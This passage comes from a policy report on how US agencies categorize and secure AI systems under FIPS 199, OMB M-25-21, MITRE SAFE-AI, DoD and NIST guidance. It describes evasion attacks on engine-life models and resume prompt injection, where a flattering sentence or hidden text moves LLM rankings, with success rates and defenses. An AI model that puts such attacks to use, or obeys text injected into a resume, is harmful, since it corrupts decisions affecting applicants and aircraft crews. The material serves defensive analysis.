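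Imagine an agency that runs firefighting aircraft. It uses one model to schedule engine repairs and another to screen applicants for its office jobs.

### How an input can move a score

An outsider can change either score by altering only the model's input, an attack researchers call evasion. Evasion leaves the model's weights intact, unlike poisoning, and doesn't require the input to contain instructions, unlike prompt injection.

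Suppose the engine model reads 14 sensors over the last 30 flights, which makes 420 numbers, and predicts how many flights are left. For small changes, the prediction moves by roughly

change in prediction ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g₄₂₀δ₄₂₀

where each δ is the change to one number and each g is how strongly the prediction responds to it. An attacker who knows which of the g's are positive can push every number in the direction that lowers the prediction. If each tiny change is worth 0.1 flights, all 420 together are worth 42. Random sensor errors of the same size would mostly cancel out, and would typically move the prediction by only about 2 flights (0.1 × √420). A model can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still be easy to fool.

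In *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, Mode and Hoque (2020) tested attacks of this kind on three types of neural network with NASA's turbofan engine data and found all three vulnerable. Inputs altered to fool one network also tended to fool the others, so an attacker may not need a copy of the agency's model.

Outsiders can reach the hiring model's input much more easily than the maintenance model's. Applicants write their own resumes and submit them through the official website, so they break no access rule and alter no stored record. To shift 420 engine readings by precise amounts, an attacker would probably have to break into the data feed and alter the readings there, which is an ordinary unauthorized change. An attacker could instead hold a heat source near a sensor. The system would then accurately record a misleading temperature,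 but the attacker would have much less precise control over the readings.

### What manipulated inputs did in tests

In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) tested a sensor attack on simulated NASA data from 100 engines. A neural network predicted each engine's remaining life in operating cycles, capped at 125. The attacker added one fixed pattern of small changes to the readings. This moved the predictions by 65 cycles on average and turned 70% of the readings from healthy engines into calls for immediate maintenance.

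The researchers then had a language model choose the maintenance action from the prediction. The attack produced a harmful decision in 54% of the cases where one was possible. The rate stayed at 54% after they added a monitor that checked the model's permissions and the origin of its data, because the model was using a permitted tool with data from an approved source, and only the predicted number was wrong.

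A check based on physics worked better. An engine's remaining life can't go up, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. The researchers' software compared each prediction with recent ones for the same engine and sent implausible jumps to a person. Harmful decisions fell to 8%, but the software also sent 8% of normal cases to a person. An idealized attacker who lowered the prediction a little at a time could still cause false alarms for 64% of the readings from healthy engines, because the software was then comparing each prediction with ones the attacker had already lowered.

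Manipulating a resume's ranking takes much less work. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rank ten synthetic resumes with equal qualifications for an IT support job. They added the sentence "This is an exceptionally well-qualified candidate" to one resume. With DeepSeek-V3.2, that resume rose by 4.2 places on average and moved up in 86% of trials. The average starting place among ten is 5.5, so it usually finished at or near the top. With GPT-4o-mini, it rose by only 0.6 places on average and moved up in 7% of trials.

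The advantage shrank as more candidates used the sentence, and nearly vanished once about 80% of them did. It was also less reliable when candidates differed in experience. In a pool where half had ten years of experience and half had five, the sentence helped a five-year candidate in 41% of the DeepSeek trials. The researchers tested only one job and two models, so the effect could be larger or smaller for other jobs or models.

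Hidden text can be more powerful. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds on 150 pairs of LinkedIn profiles and job postings, and some attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. Telling the model to reject anyone who tried to cheat cut attack success by 10.1 percentage points but raised false rejections by 12.5%, so an agency using this defense would turn away some honest applicants.

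Clearly separating the resume from the agency's instructions helps against hidden commands. In *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), this separation cut compliance with hidden commands from about 96% to under 6%, although one model kept complying under one version of the defense. Separation offers less protection against a flattering sentence, because that sentence is part of the material the model is supposed to evaluate.

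### Rating the score as information

Like the benefits chatbot's answers, a score can be an information type with its own integrity rating, which should depend on how the agency uses the score. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* bases an AI output's status as a federal record partly on whether the agency relies on it in decision-making. The guidance doesn't set security policy, but similar reasoning applies to integrity ratings. For example, a failure prediction matters more if the agency uses it to decide whether to ground an aircraft than if nobody reads it.

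It is less clear that a manipulated score is a loss of integrity. A better reading of FIPS 199 is that applicants may supply evidence but may not set their own scores, so someone who hides white text on a white page to fool the software has caused an improper change to the agency's information. A visible boast is much harder to call improper, even if it has the same effect. A strict reader could still conclude that nobody modified anything, because applicants may describe themselves favorably, the resume is authentic, and the model calculates its score as designed.

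As with the backdoored model, the analyst can rate integrity without settling this, because an intruder could also change the score directly. Here are illustrative categories for the agency's two systems, first without the score and then with it:

| Workflow | What the analyst rates | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Impact level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine maintenance | Sensor readings and repair history | Low | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
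| Engine maintenance | The same, plus the score and the work orders it produces | Low | **High** | Low | **High** |
| Hiring | Resumes and applicant files | Moderate | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Hiring | The same, plus the score and the shortlist it produces | Moderate | **Moderate** | Low | Moderate |

The engine system moves up to the high baseline because a false score could keep a failing engine in the air and kill the crew. The attack pattern in the experiment caused needless repairs, which Arunkumar and colleagues priced at $200 each, compared with $50,000 for a missed failure. The integrity rating has to reflect the missed failure. A moderate rating would be easier to defend if the score only decided the order in which mechanics inspect engines, and they inspected every engine before its next flight anyway.

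A careful analyst could reach a rating of high without listing the score, as the power plant's managers did with their sensor data. But an analyst who sees only old engine readings can easily treat them as routine equipment records.

For hiring, including the score in the categorization raises integrity from low to moderate, since a false score could keep someone from being hired. The baseline stays the same because the personal details in the resumes already make the system moderate. But if integrity were rated low, the agency might be able to drop SI-10, the control on checking inputs.

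Even the right security category brings little protection against evasion. SI-10 can reject a reading outside its normal range, but small changes usually stay inside it. A fixed range for the prediction has a similar weakness. In Arunkumar and colleagues' tests, an attacker who stayed within such a range could cause a false alarm for 53% of the readings from healthy engines and hide the danger in 15% of those from failing ones. When the attacker manipulated a single reading, comparing predictions with the engine's own history cut these figures to 5% and zero.

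An agency could require that comparison under SI-15, which covers checking a program's output against what the agency expects. NIST lists SI-15 as a possible addition for these workflows, but no baseline includes it. Staff in both workflows update the model with repair or hiring outcomes, so the agency would also need to check the scores before reusing those outcomes. Otherwise, a needless repair or an undeserved hire could become poisoned training data.

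### The high-impact AI label

The White House budget office, OMB, has a separate label for AI that drives important decisions. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), better known as M-25-21, defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
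- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment or other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive or classified information

High-impact AI is AI whose output has important consequences, whether or not anyone attacks it. The name is confusing because "high-impact system" means something different in FIPS 200.

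Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use:

1. Test the AI before deployment.
2. Complete an impact assessment, with a review by someone in the agency who did not develop the AI.
3. Monitor its performance and any harmful effects.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Offer affected people a human review and an appeal, where appropriate.
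7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

OMB gave agencies until April 3, 2026, to document these practices and told them to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

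Compliance has been uneven. Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses of all kinds for 2025, excluding those at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. FedScoop also asked 28 agencies about the April deadline, and a few appeared to have missed it entirely (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete.

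Later in the year, a Treasury watchdog found that two of five high-impact uses it examined at the IRS had no documented impact assessment. The IRS agreed to finish its assessments by November 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*.

### High-impact and moderate at once

OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for pre-employment screening for federal jobs. If the agency's hiring model rejects applicants by itself, it is high-impact AI on a moderate-impact system. The two ratings are consistent because losing a job opportunity significantly affects a person's life, but for harm to individuals, FIPS 199 reserves the high rating for cases involving deaths or life-threatening injuries.

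The two schemes can disagree in the other direction as well:

| System | FIPS 199 impact level | Label under M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Engine model that issues work orders | High | High-impact |
| Hiring model that rejects applicants | Moderate | High-impact |
| Search tool for files on undercover officers | High | Probably not high-impact |

The search tool needs strong protection because a leak could get someone killed, but its output may not be the principal basis for any decision.

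Whether the hiring model is high-impact depends on how much work the agency leaves to people. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told agencies that AI supporting applicant evaluation probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OMB's definition allows this reading because a score that only supports an evaluation may not be a principal basis for the decision. But OMB also writes that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. If a model ranks 400 applicants and a specialist reads only the top 40 resumes, the score effectively decides the other 360 cases. A candidate who gains four places and crosses the cutoff displaces another applicant whose resume would have been read.

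The specialist can't rely on the model's explanations to spot manipulation. In Roy and colleagues' tests, attacks reversed 93 decisions, and in every case the model's assessment or stated reasons contained new errors. The specialist would have to check the resume itself.

### Keeping the schemes separate

There are good reasons to keep security categorization separate from the review of an AI system's other risks, such as bias. A hiring model trained on biased decisions may underrate women even if no one has attacked it, and on a plain reading of FIPS 199 that is not a security loss. Moving the system to the high baseline would add security measures that do little to make the scores fairer. OMB also keeps the two approvals separate, so accepting the risk of an AI use does not replace authorization of the information system.

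*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar division between safety specialists, who have mostly tried to prevent accidental harm to the outside world, and security specialists, who have mostly tried to protect systems from attackers. Safety specialists can use past data to make a reasonable estimate of how often accidents will happen. That method doesn't work for attacks, because an attacker can look for a one-in-a-million failure and trigger it every time. In the engine example, random errors moved the prediction by about 2 flights, while deliberate errors of the same size moved it by 42.

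Qi and colleagues still want risk managers to consider safety and security together, since an attack on a system can harm people outside it. This makes particular sense for rating outputs, because a false score that keeps a failing engine in the air can kill the crew whether it came from an attacker or a worn sensor. A security analyst rating the score's integrity needs to know the AI's purpose and its potential effects on the public, which are described in the impact assessment but not in an inventory of files.

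Security staff can help with the AI assessment in return. OMB lists adversarial evasion among the sources of AI risk, but a team that tests a hiring model only on ordinary resumes could easily miss that one sentence can move a candidate up four places.

An agency can get these benefits and still keep two labels. Whenever officials label a use high-impact, they could ask the security analyst to reconsider the integrity rating, without requiring a particular level. For hiring, the analyst would raise integrity only from low to moderate. OMB also requires agencies to plan for reassessment after significant modifications to an AI system, which would be a good time to recheck the security category.

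Analysts should not treat a missing label as evidence that the harm is small. The General Services Administration's inventory did not sort AI uses by risk when FedScoop checked it. Under OPM's reading, a hiring tool may avoid the label because a specialist makes the final choice, even if that specialist never sees most of the resumes.

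## MITRE and Pentagon guidance on controls for AI systems

In most of the cases so far, some of the most useful controls were not in any baseline, so an agency got them only if someone knew to add them. MITRE and the Defense Department have both published lists of controls for AI systems that should help. Their guidance differs on how much attention to pay to the system's category first.

MITRE's SAFE-AI report, from April 2025, is the clearest statement of the view that categorization can stay as it is. Kressel and colleagues change three of the seven steps in the Risk Management Framework and call the other four, including Categorize, "largely unaffected". The changes are modest:

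- **Prepare:** the agency brings in AI experts, reconsiders how much AI risk it will tolerate, covers AI in its organization-wide risk assessment, and checks that the controls its systems share also suit AI.
- **Select:** staff look up the threats to an AI system and add the matching controls to its security plan.
- **Assess:** assessors interview the system's owners, using prepared questions about each control.

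### Four elements and 40 threats

Kressel and colleagues divide an AI system into four elements. For the benefits chatbot, they would look like this:

| Element | What it covers | In the benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Network, computing and storage | The agency's servers |
| AI platform | Application, AI software and operating system | The program that assembles each input and filters the answers |
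| AI model | The program that turns inputs into outputs | The weights and the code that runs them |
| AI data | Data for training and tuning | The public documents the model learned from |

The four elements help staff decide where a control applies. User prompts, retrieved documents and outputs have no element of their own, so an analyst who used the elements as a list of information types would miss much of what FIPS 199 requires agencies to rate.

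The threats come mainly from ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI. For each of 40 threats, Kressel and colleagues describe the concern, list SP 800-53 controls under the elements they apply to, and describe the residual risk, which remains after the agency applies the controls.

Take the repository that holds the weights of a fraud-detection model. The relevant threat is "model exposure", in which an attacker copies the model or learns enough about it to build an equivalent. Kressel and colleagues list 12 controls for the model itself:

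| Lowest baseline with the control | Controls |
|---|---|
| Low | AC-3 (enforcing access rules), AC-20 (use of outside systems), AU-2 and AU-3 (logging), CM-5 (who may make changes), CM-7 (turning off unneeded functions), SC-12 (managing encryption keys) |
| Moderate | AC-5 (separation of duties), AC-6 (least privilege), SC-4 (data left behind in shared resources), SC-28 (protecting stored information) |
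| None | SI-20 (tainting) |

Tainting means planting something in the model that would help the agency detect whether someone has taken it. An assessor would ask how the agency has done this, which permissions each group of users has, and whether any group has more than it needs.

The residual risk is that outsiders could learn how the model works from published papers, or that the model could reveal sensitive details during normal use. The second risk is serious for a fraud model, because an employee with permission to query it could test false claims without opening the weights file.

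The prepared questions should help assessors who know little about AI, but the expected answers set no standard for how well a control must work. On indirect prompt injection, for example, the assessor asks what input checks the platform has. The expected answer is that the platform has such checks, with a blank for their names, so an owner could name a filter that stops half of all attacks.

### Does the category matter to MITRE's list?

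SAFE-AI marks 100 controls and enhancements as important for AI systems and shows which NIST baselines include each one. Counting them gives:

| Lowest baseline with the control | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 52 | AC-3, access enforcement; SR-11, component authenticity |
| Moderate | 26 | AC-6, least privilege; SI-7, integrity checks; SI-10, input validation |
| High | 7 | AC-2(12), monitoring for atypical use; CA-8, penetration testing |
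| None | 15 | AC-4(9), human review; CM-14, signed components; SR-4, provenance |

Even a high-impact system starts without 15 of the 100 controls on MITRE's list, while a low-impact system starts without 48. Categorizing a system as high rather than low therefore gives the agency 33 more of these controls automatically, and most of that increase comes between low and moderate.

Kressel and colleagues want all 100 controls in the security plan of every AI system, which would make agencies depend much less on getting the category right. But an agency would then have to add 48 controls to the low baseline of 149, even for a system as harmless as a museum's visitor guide. Kressel and colleagues also recommend choosing controls in line with the level of risk, which agencies normally start to judge by categorizing the system.

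SAFE-AI's own rule that weights inherit the sensitivity of their training data is harder to reconcile with a "largely unaffected" Categorize step. The procedure is largely the same, since the analyst still lists information types, rates them and takes the highest rating, but the result can change. Adding the fine-tuned adapter to the model repository raised the repository's confidentiality rating from low to moderate.

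SAFE-AI does not assign anyone to make that change. NIST's Prepare step has 18 tasks, including one for identifying information types and one for following information through its life cycle. SAFE-AI expands four of the 18, but neither of those two. Its 100 controls also omit RA-2, the SP 800-53 control that requires agencies to categorize their systems, so assessors get no prepared questions about it. An agency could therefore follow SAFE-AI carefully and still have a rating that predates the fine-tuning.

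### The High Value Asset overlay

An agency can also strengthen a system's protection, without changing its category, by designating it a high value asset. These are systems or information so important that losing them would seriously harm the agency's ability to do its work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes an overlay for protecting them, and Kressel and colleagues reproduce the control list from version 2.0, dated January 2021. The list has 113 controls and enhancements for individual systems and 13 for the organization as a whole.

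The list would help with some of the earlier problems. It includes RA-2 and SR-4(3), which covers checking that a component is genuine and unaltered and is not in any NIST baseline. But it leaves out tainting and the check on program outputs (SI-15), and SAFE-AI adds no instructions for applying it to a model.

The designation could suit the fraud-model repository because it depends on the importance of the agency's work, not on how sensitive a file looks. Someone still has to recognize that a file of numbers is important, the same judgment the analyst needed to make when rating it.

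### The Pentagon's tailoring guide

The Defense Department (DoD) published the first version of its *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* in July 2024. David McKeown, then its chief information security officer, told Federal News Network that the guidance was less "prescriptive" than other overlays, "but it's a start". The second version, from July 2025, added controls for assessing AI models.

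Like MITRE, DoD (2025) keeps the existing method of categorization. It offers no AI information types and no suggested ratings, and writes that the category will depend on the system's mission, the impact on that mission, and the information involved. But it gives the step far more attention than MITRE does:

- System owners should complete the tasks on information types and the information life cycle as early as possible. These are the two Prepare tasks that MITRE leaves as they are.
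- Records of where training data came from should help staff categorize the resulting system.
- Data security plans should consider whether information becomes more sensitive in combination.
- Staff should review the system's outputs as it develops, and decide whether to add information types or change the category. They should do this at least every time the system comes up for reauthorization.

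The last item is especially useful because it makes a system's outputs a reason to reconsider its rating. In the aircraft and hiring examples, an analyst who looked only at the inputs underrated integrity. DoD leaves the final decision on recategorizing to the authorizing official, the senior person who accepts the system's risk.

DoD splits an AI system into two layers, the infrastructure and the model. The infrastructure is the hosting environment, including computing, storage and networks, and it needs an authorization to operate. The model needs only a cybersecurity assessment, which staff add to the infrastructure's file. Adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorization.

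This saves time, but a system can easily keep its old category after the reasons for it no longer apply. For example, an air base might have an approved server where one model summarizes repair manuals. If staff add a second model that recommends which aircraft are fit to fly, the server's integrity rating may still reflect only the manuals, even though a wrong recommendation could kill a crew.

Under DoD guidance, the evidence for a new model should include recommendations on its category, and a change in the system's risk should lead to a new authorization. Both safeguards should work at the air base if the people assessing the model know what the recommendations are for. If they check only for software flaws, a wrong category could last until the next reauthorization.

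### What the mapping tables contain

DoD matches threats to controls in four stages and marks whether each control applies to the infrastructure, the model or both:

| Stage | Approximate number of controls and enhancements |
|---|---|
| Design | 15 |
| Development | 200 |
| Deployment and use | 120 |
| Monitoring | 5 |

Many entries appear in more than one stage. DoD recommends them as a starting point and lets each program choose those that are appropriate and feasible.

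The DoD tables are harder to use than MITRE's. In SAFE-AI, an analyst can look up indirect prompt injection and find six controls. DoD lists 23 threats for deployment and use, from injection attacks to theft of intellectual property, and addresses them all with one paragraph of general advice and one table of 120 entries. An analyst can't tell which entries address which threat.

Still, the two lists include some of the controls that the earlier cases needed and that no NIST baseline contains:

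| Control | Case where it would help | In MITRE's 100? | In DoD's tables? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | A rogue operator at the power plant | No | No |
| AC-4(9), human review of information flows | An assistant that sends messages | Yes | No |
| SI-10(6), injection prevention | The hospital supply assistant | No | No |
| SI-15, checking outputs | A false engine score | No | Yes |
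| SR-4, provenance | A downloaded model | Yes | Yes |
| SR-6(1), testing suppliers' products | A backdoored drug-report model | No | Yes, but only for infrastructure |

SR-6(1) is the most surprising row because DoD marks the control only for the infrastructure, even though the risk of a backdoor in a bought model is a good reason to test the supplier's product. DoD does ask elsewhere for models to be tested, so the gap may not matter much in practice. SI-7, which covers detecting unauthorized changes, is listed under development but not under deployment and use, when an intruder might alter the weights of a working model. A system whose baseline includes SI-7 would have the control anyway.

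The guide was optional when DoD wrote it, but part of the department has since made a rule that depends on it. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported that an instruction governing AI tools for writing software took effect on September 8, 2026. For proprietary software, staff may use only AI tools developed with the guide's cybersecurity requirements and formally approved by the department, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. It isn't obvious what those requirements involve, because the guide lets each program choose its controls.

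### Three ratings that stay separate

Agencies categorize national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and classified information, under CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the interagency Committee on National Security Systems. DoD uses CNSSI 1253 for all its systems, including those that other agencies would categorize under FIPS 199.

CNSSI 1253 uses the same three security objectives and the same three levels. The difference comes when staff select controls. Under FIPS 200, the highest of the three ratings decides the whole baseline. CNSSI 1253 skips that step and assigns controls to each objective at each level:

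starting controls = controls for the confidentiality rating + controls for the integrity rating + controls for the availability rating

A control that appears more than once counts only once. Each of the three objectives has three levels, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible combinations instead of three baselines.

The server that stores only publicly downloadable weights for marking urgent drug reports is rated low for confidentiality, high for integrity and low for availability. FIPS 200 gives it the whole high baseline, including many controls for protecting secrets it doesn't have, unless the agency downgrades those controls. Under CNSSI 1253, the server would start with strong integrity controls and low-level confidentiality controls, which seems a better fit for a public model that people rely on for important decisions.

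Separate ratings also make mistakes more serious. The analyst who filed the fraud model's weights under System Development left confidentiality at low, but the repository still got the moderate baseline because of its integrity rating. Under CNSSI 1253, controls that serve only confidentiality would stay at the low level. The department therefore has more reason than a civilian agency to rate weights correctly.

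CNSSI 1253 also assumes that insiders and advanced persistent threats are present, while NIST's baselines leave organizations to address both through tailoring. This matters for the theft of model weights because an employee with access may be able to copy them without breaking in.

The current version dates from July 2022 and may change. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum directed the committee and OMB to issue policy on governing AI, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*.

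### The department's cloud levels

DoD also gives cloud services numbered Impact Levels, which are easy to confuse with low, moderate and high. They show what kind of information the department may put in a particular cloud:

| Cloud level | Information |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other information of low sensitivity |
| 4 | CUI |
| 5 | More sensitive CUI, and unclassified national security systems |
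| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |

DoD accepts a cloud service for Level 2 if it has an authorization from FedRAMP, the government-wide program that reviews cloud services so that agencies can reuse the results. Level 4 also requires DoD-specific controls.

The levels follow the sensitivity of the information fairly closely, so the inheritance rule applies to them easily. If staff fine-tune a public model on CUI, they should move the weights from Level 2 to at least Level 4. The levels are a weaker guide to the risk of tampering. A public model that recommends which aircraft can fly contains no secrets, so someone who looked only at the file might choose Level 2. Level 5 partly corrects for this, because it covers national security systems even when their information is unclassified.

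### What Congress required

On December 18, 2025, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 became law, with two sections on securing the department's AI. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a department-wide cybersecurity policy for AI. The policy must cover the whole life of a system, draw on industry frameworks, set standards for testing and monitoring, and require staff training. It must also address seven named threats:

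| Threat | What happens | What the agency could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Model serialization attack | Code hidden in a saved model runs when someone opens the file | Any of the three objectives |
| Model tampering | Someone alters the model | Integrity |
| Data leakage | Sensitive information gets out | Confidentiality |
| Adversarial prompt injection | Text in the input takes over the model | Confidentiality or integrity |
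| Model extraction | Someone copies the model, often by querying it | Confidentiality |
| Model jailbreak | A user gets around the model's safeguards | Depends on what the model then does |
| Supply chain attack | Someone compromises a component before the agency receives it | Any of the three objectives |

These closely match the earlier cases. Congress did not list attacks whose main purpose is to make a system unavailable, although the policy may cover more than Congress listed. Section 1512 doesn't mention categorization, so the department could meet it by adding controls without changing the ratings, as MITRE did.

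U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is aimed mainly at contractors that develop, store, run or host AI for the Defense Department. It requires a security framework, which the department must then write into its contracting rules. The protected technology includes model weights, source code and training data. Security must be proportional to the risk to national security or foreign policy if someone steals or tampers with the technology. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems.

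Section 1513 comes closer than FIPS 199 to rating model weights in their own right. An analyst applying it would ask what a thief could do with the model, without first having to find the model in a catalogue of government functions. However, Congress also told the department to weigh stronger security against how much it would slow AI development. A contractor could use that to argue for a lower tier, whereas FIPS 199 ratings depend only on the potential harm.

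The results so far are hard to see from outside:

| Requirement | Deadline | Public sign of it by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity policy (1512) | June 16, 2026 | None |
| Report on current practices and gaps (1512) | August 31, 2026 | None |
| Status update (1513) | June 16, 2026 | None |
| Security framework for contractors (1513) | No date set | None |

The department may have met some of these deadlines, but the report and the status update go to congressional committees, which need not publish them. The report was still outstanding in August, according to *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. There has been some movement on training. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*, reported a senior official's plans in November.

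The contractor framework may take much longer. Congress told the department to build it on existing programs, including Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks the security of defense contractors. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that CMMC took years to finalize after Congress first provided for it. On July 13, 2026, the department suspended the program's second phase, due to start in November, and began a review to reduce the burden on companies. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* attributes the halt partly to businesses' trouble meeting the existing standards.

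Until the framework exists, section 1513 changes little for a contractor that holds the flaw-finding model trained on public reports. Congress has told the department to base the model's security on the harm a thief could do with it, but the department has not yet published the requirements the contractor would have to meet.

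## NIST's control overlays for AI systems

Civilian agencies are also waiting for AI security guidance. NIST is writing overlays that will list the SP 800-53 controls an agency should consider for an AI system, including some outside the system's baseline, and explain how to apply them. So far it has published an outline of one overlay, with sample entries for 11 controls. These samples are enough to check whether a higher FIPS 199 rating would have led to the same controls.

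### From COSAiS to COSIS

The project grew out of feedback at an April 2025 workshop, according to NIST's bulletin *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. In the webinar slides *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) complained that guidelines on AI security were often very high-level. They wanted guidelines that assessors could check consistently.

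NIST (2025) released a concept paper on August 14 for a project called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). The paper proposed five use cases, which NIST now plans to cover in four reports. A fifth report, IR 8605, will explain the method.

| Use case | Planned report | Closest example so far |
|---|---|---|
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | IR 8605A | The engine and hiring models |
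| Adapting and using generative AI | IR 8605B | The letter-drafting model |
| Security controls for AI developers | IR 8605C | The flaw-finding model |
| Using a single AI agent | IR 8605D | The hospital supply assistant |
| Using several AI agents together | IR 8605D | A team of such assistants |

Some systems will need more than one overlay, and NIST intends agencies to combine them. For example, the engine experiment combined a neural network with a language model, so an agency using that design would need the predictive overlay and at least one other.

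The benefits chatbot may not fit any of the five use cases. Pillitteri and Vassilev described the generative AI use case as employees using a model for internal work, such as writing summaries. A chatbot that answers veterans is open to far more people outside the agency, so leaving it out would be odd. NIST may have widened the scope since then.

The project has fallen behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, and then set new dates in its January outline:

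| Step | Target | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public workshop | October to December 2025 | Scheduled for January 14, 2026 |
| First public draft | Early fiscal 2026 | An annotated outline for discussion, on January 8, 2026 |
| Drafts of IR 8605 and IR 8605A | By the end of June 2026 | None listed |
| Drafts of the other three reports | During 2026 and 2027 | None listed |
| Final versions of all five | 2027, if resources allow | Not yet due |

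On October 20, 2026, following the executive order on "Super Intelligence", NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists no public draft. NIST did not change its earlier documents, so the outline still uses the term AI.

Pillitteri and Vassilev presented generative AI as the first use case, but NIST outlined predictive AI first and put agents last in its planned order. The hospital's supply office may therefore wait the longest for its overlay, although its assistant is the most exposed to prompt injection.

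### How NIST chooses the controls

NIST describes three steps in the January outline:

1. Match the attacks in its AI taxonomy to SP 800-53 controls.
2. Identify which of those controls the moderate baseline already includes, and assume that the agency has them.
3. Tailor the controls to the use case.

Step 2 doesn't remove anything from the list. If a control is already in the moderate baseline, NIST can still include it in the overlay with advice on applying it to AI.

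Pillitteri and Vassilev illustrated their earlier version of the method with model poisoning and listed 11 controls that might help, including least privilege, integrity checks and supply chain controls. In the last step, an agency would compare the list with the controls it had and ask whether those existing controls addressed the AI-specific part of the risk. In the January version, NIST replaced that comparison with an assumption that every AI system is rated moderate under FIPS 199 and that the agency has implemented the whole moderate baseline.

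The overlay assumes the moderate baseline, which is a reasonable starting point for many of the systems described so far. But the repository of fraud-model weights that one analyst filed under General Information and rated low starts from the low baseline. NIST also allows an overlay to list an enhancement without its base control, on the assumption that the agency already has the base control. Three of the sample controls are enhancements of SA-11 (developer testing) or SA-15 (development processes), and the low baseline contains neither, so the agency would be adding enhancements to controls it doesn't have.

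NIST rates predictive maintenance, one of its two workflows for this overlay, as moderate. The firefighting agency's engine model does the same job but should be rated high. The method allows the agency to start from the high baseline and add the overlay to it. But a hurried analyst may well copy NIST's moderate rating, and the agency would then miss the extra controls in the high baseline.

NIST says in a footnote that it intends to revisit the assumption, and it asked reviewers for other ways to decide which controls an agency already has. NIST currently marks only whether each control is in the moderate baseline. One simple option would be to mark this for all three baselines.

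### The 11 sample controls

Here are the samples, checked against NIST's tables for the moderate and high baselines:

| Control | Moderate | High | NIST's advice for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Yes | Yes | Limit what people, programs and models can reach |
| CM-2, baseline configuration | Yes | Yes | Record the machine learning libraries, data pipeline and model settings |
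| CM-4, impact analyses | Yes | Yes | Check how even a small configuration change affects the model's behavior |
| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | Yes | Yes | Scan at deployment and after significant changes to the model or pipeline |
| SI-4(2), real-time monitoring tools | Yes | Yes | Look for attempts to poison, fool or copy the model |
| SA-11(2), threat modeling | **No** | **No** | Keep track of threats to the model, its data and its tools |
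| SA-15(1), quality metrics | **No** | **No** | Deploy the model only if it meets set standards |
| SA-15(8), reuse of threat information | **No** | **No** | Learn from existing AI deployments |
| SC-5(3), detecting denial of service | **No** | **No** | Watch for inputs or updates that degrade the model |
| SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | **No** | **No** | Stop the model and its training data from leaking through use |
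| SI-3(8), detecting unauthorized commands | **No** | **No** | Screen incoming data for system commands |

Six of the 11 are in neither the moderate nor the high baseline. The same is true of SI-15, on checking outputs, which NIST names as one of 48 further candidates for this overlay.

Across all 59 controls and enhancements, the pattern is similar:

| Lowest baseline with the control | Samples | Other candidates | Total |
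|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| Moderate | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| High | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Privacy baseline only | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| None | 6 | 22 | 28 |

If the firefighting agency corrected its engine model's rating from moderate to high, it would gain three of the 59 controls: penetration testing (CA-8), separate test environments (CM-4(1)) and automatic responses to integrity violations (SI-7(5)). It would still lack 28 that no baseline contains, so the correction would add very little protection against attacks on the model itself. The agency should still correct the rating because the high baseline has many other controls that a safety-critical system needs.

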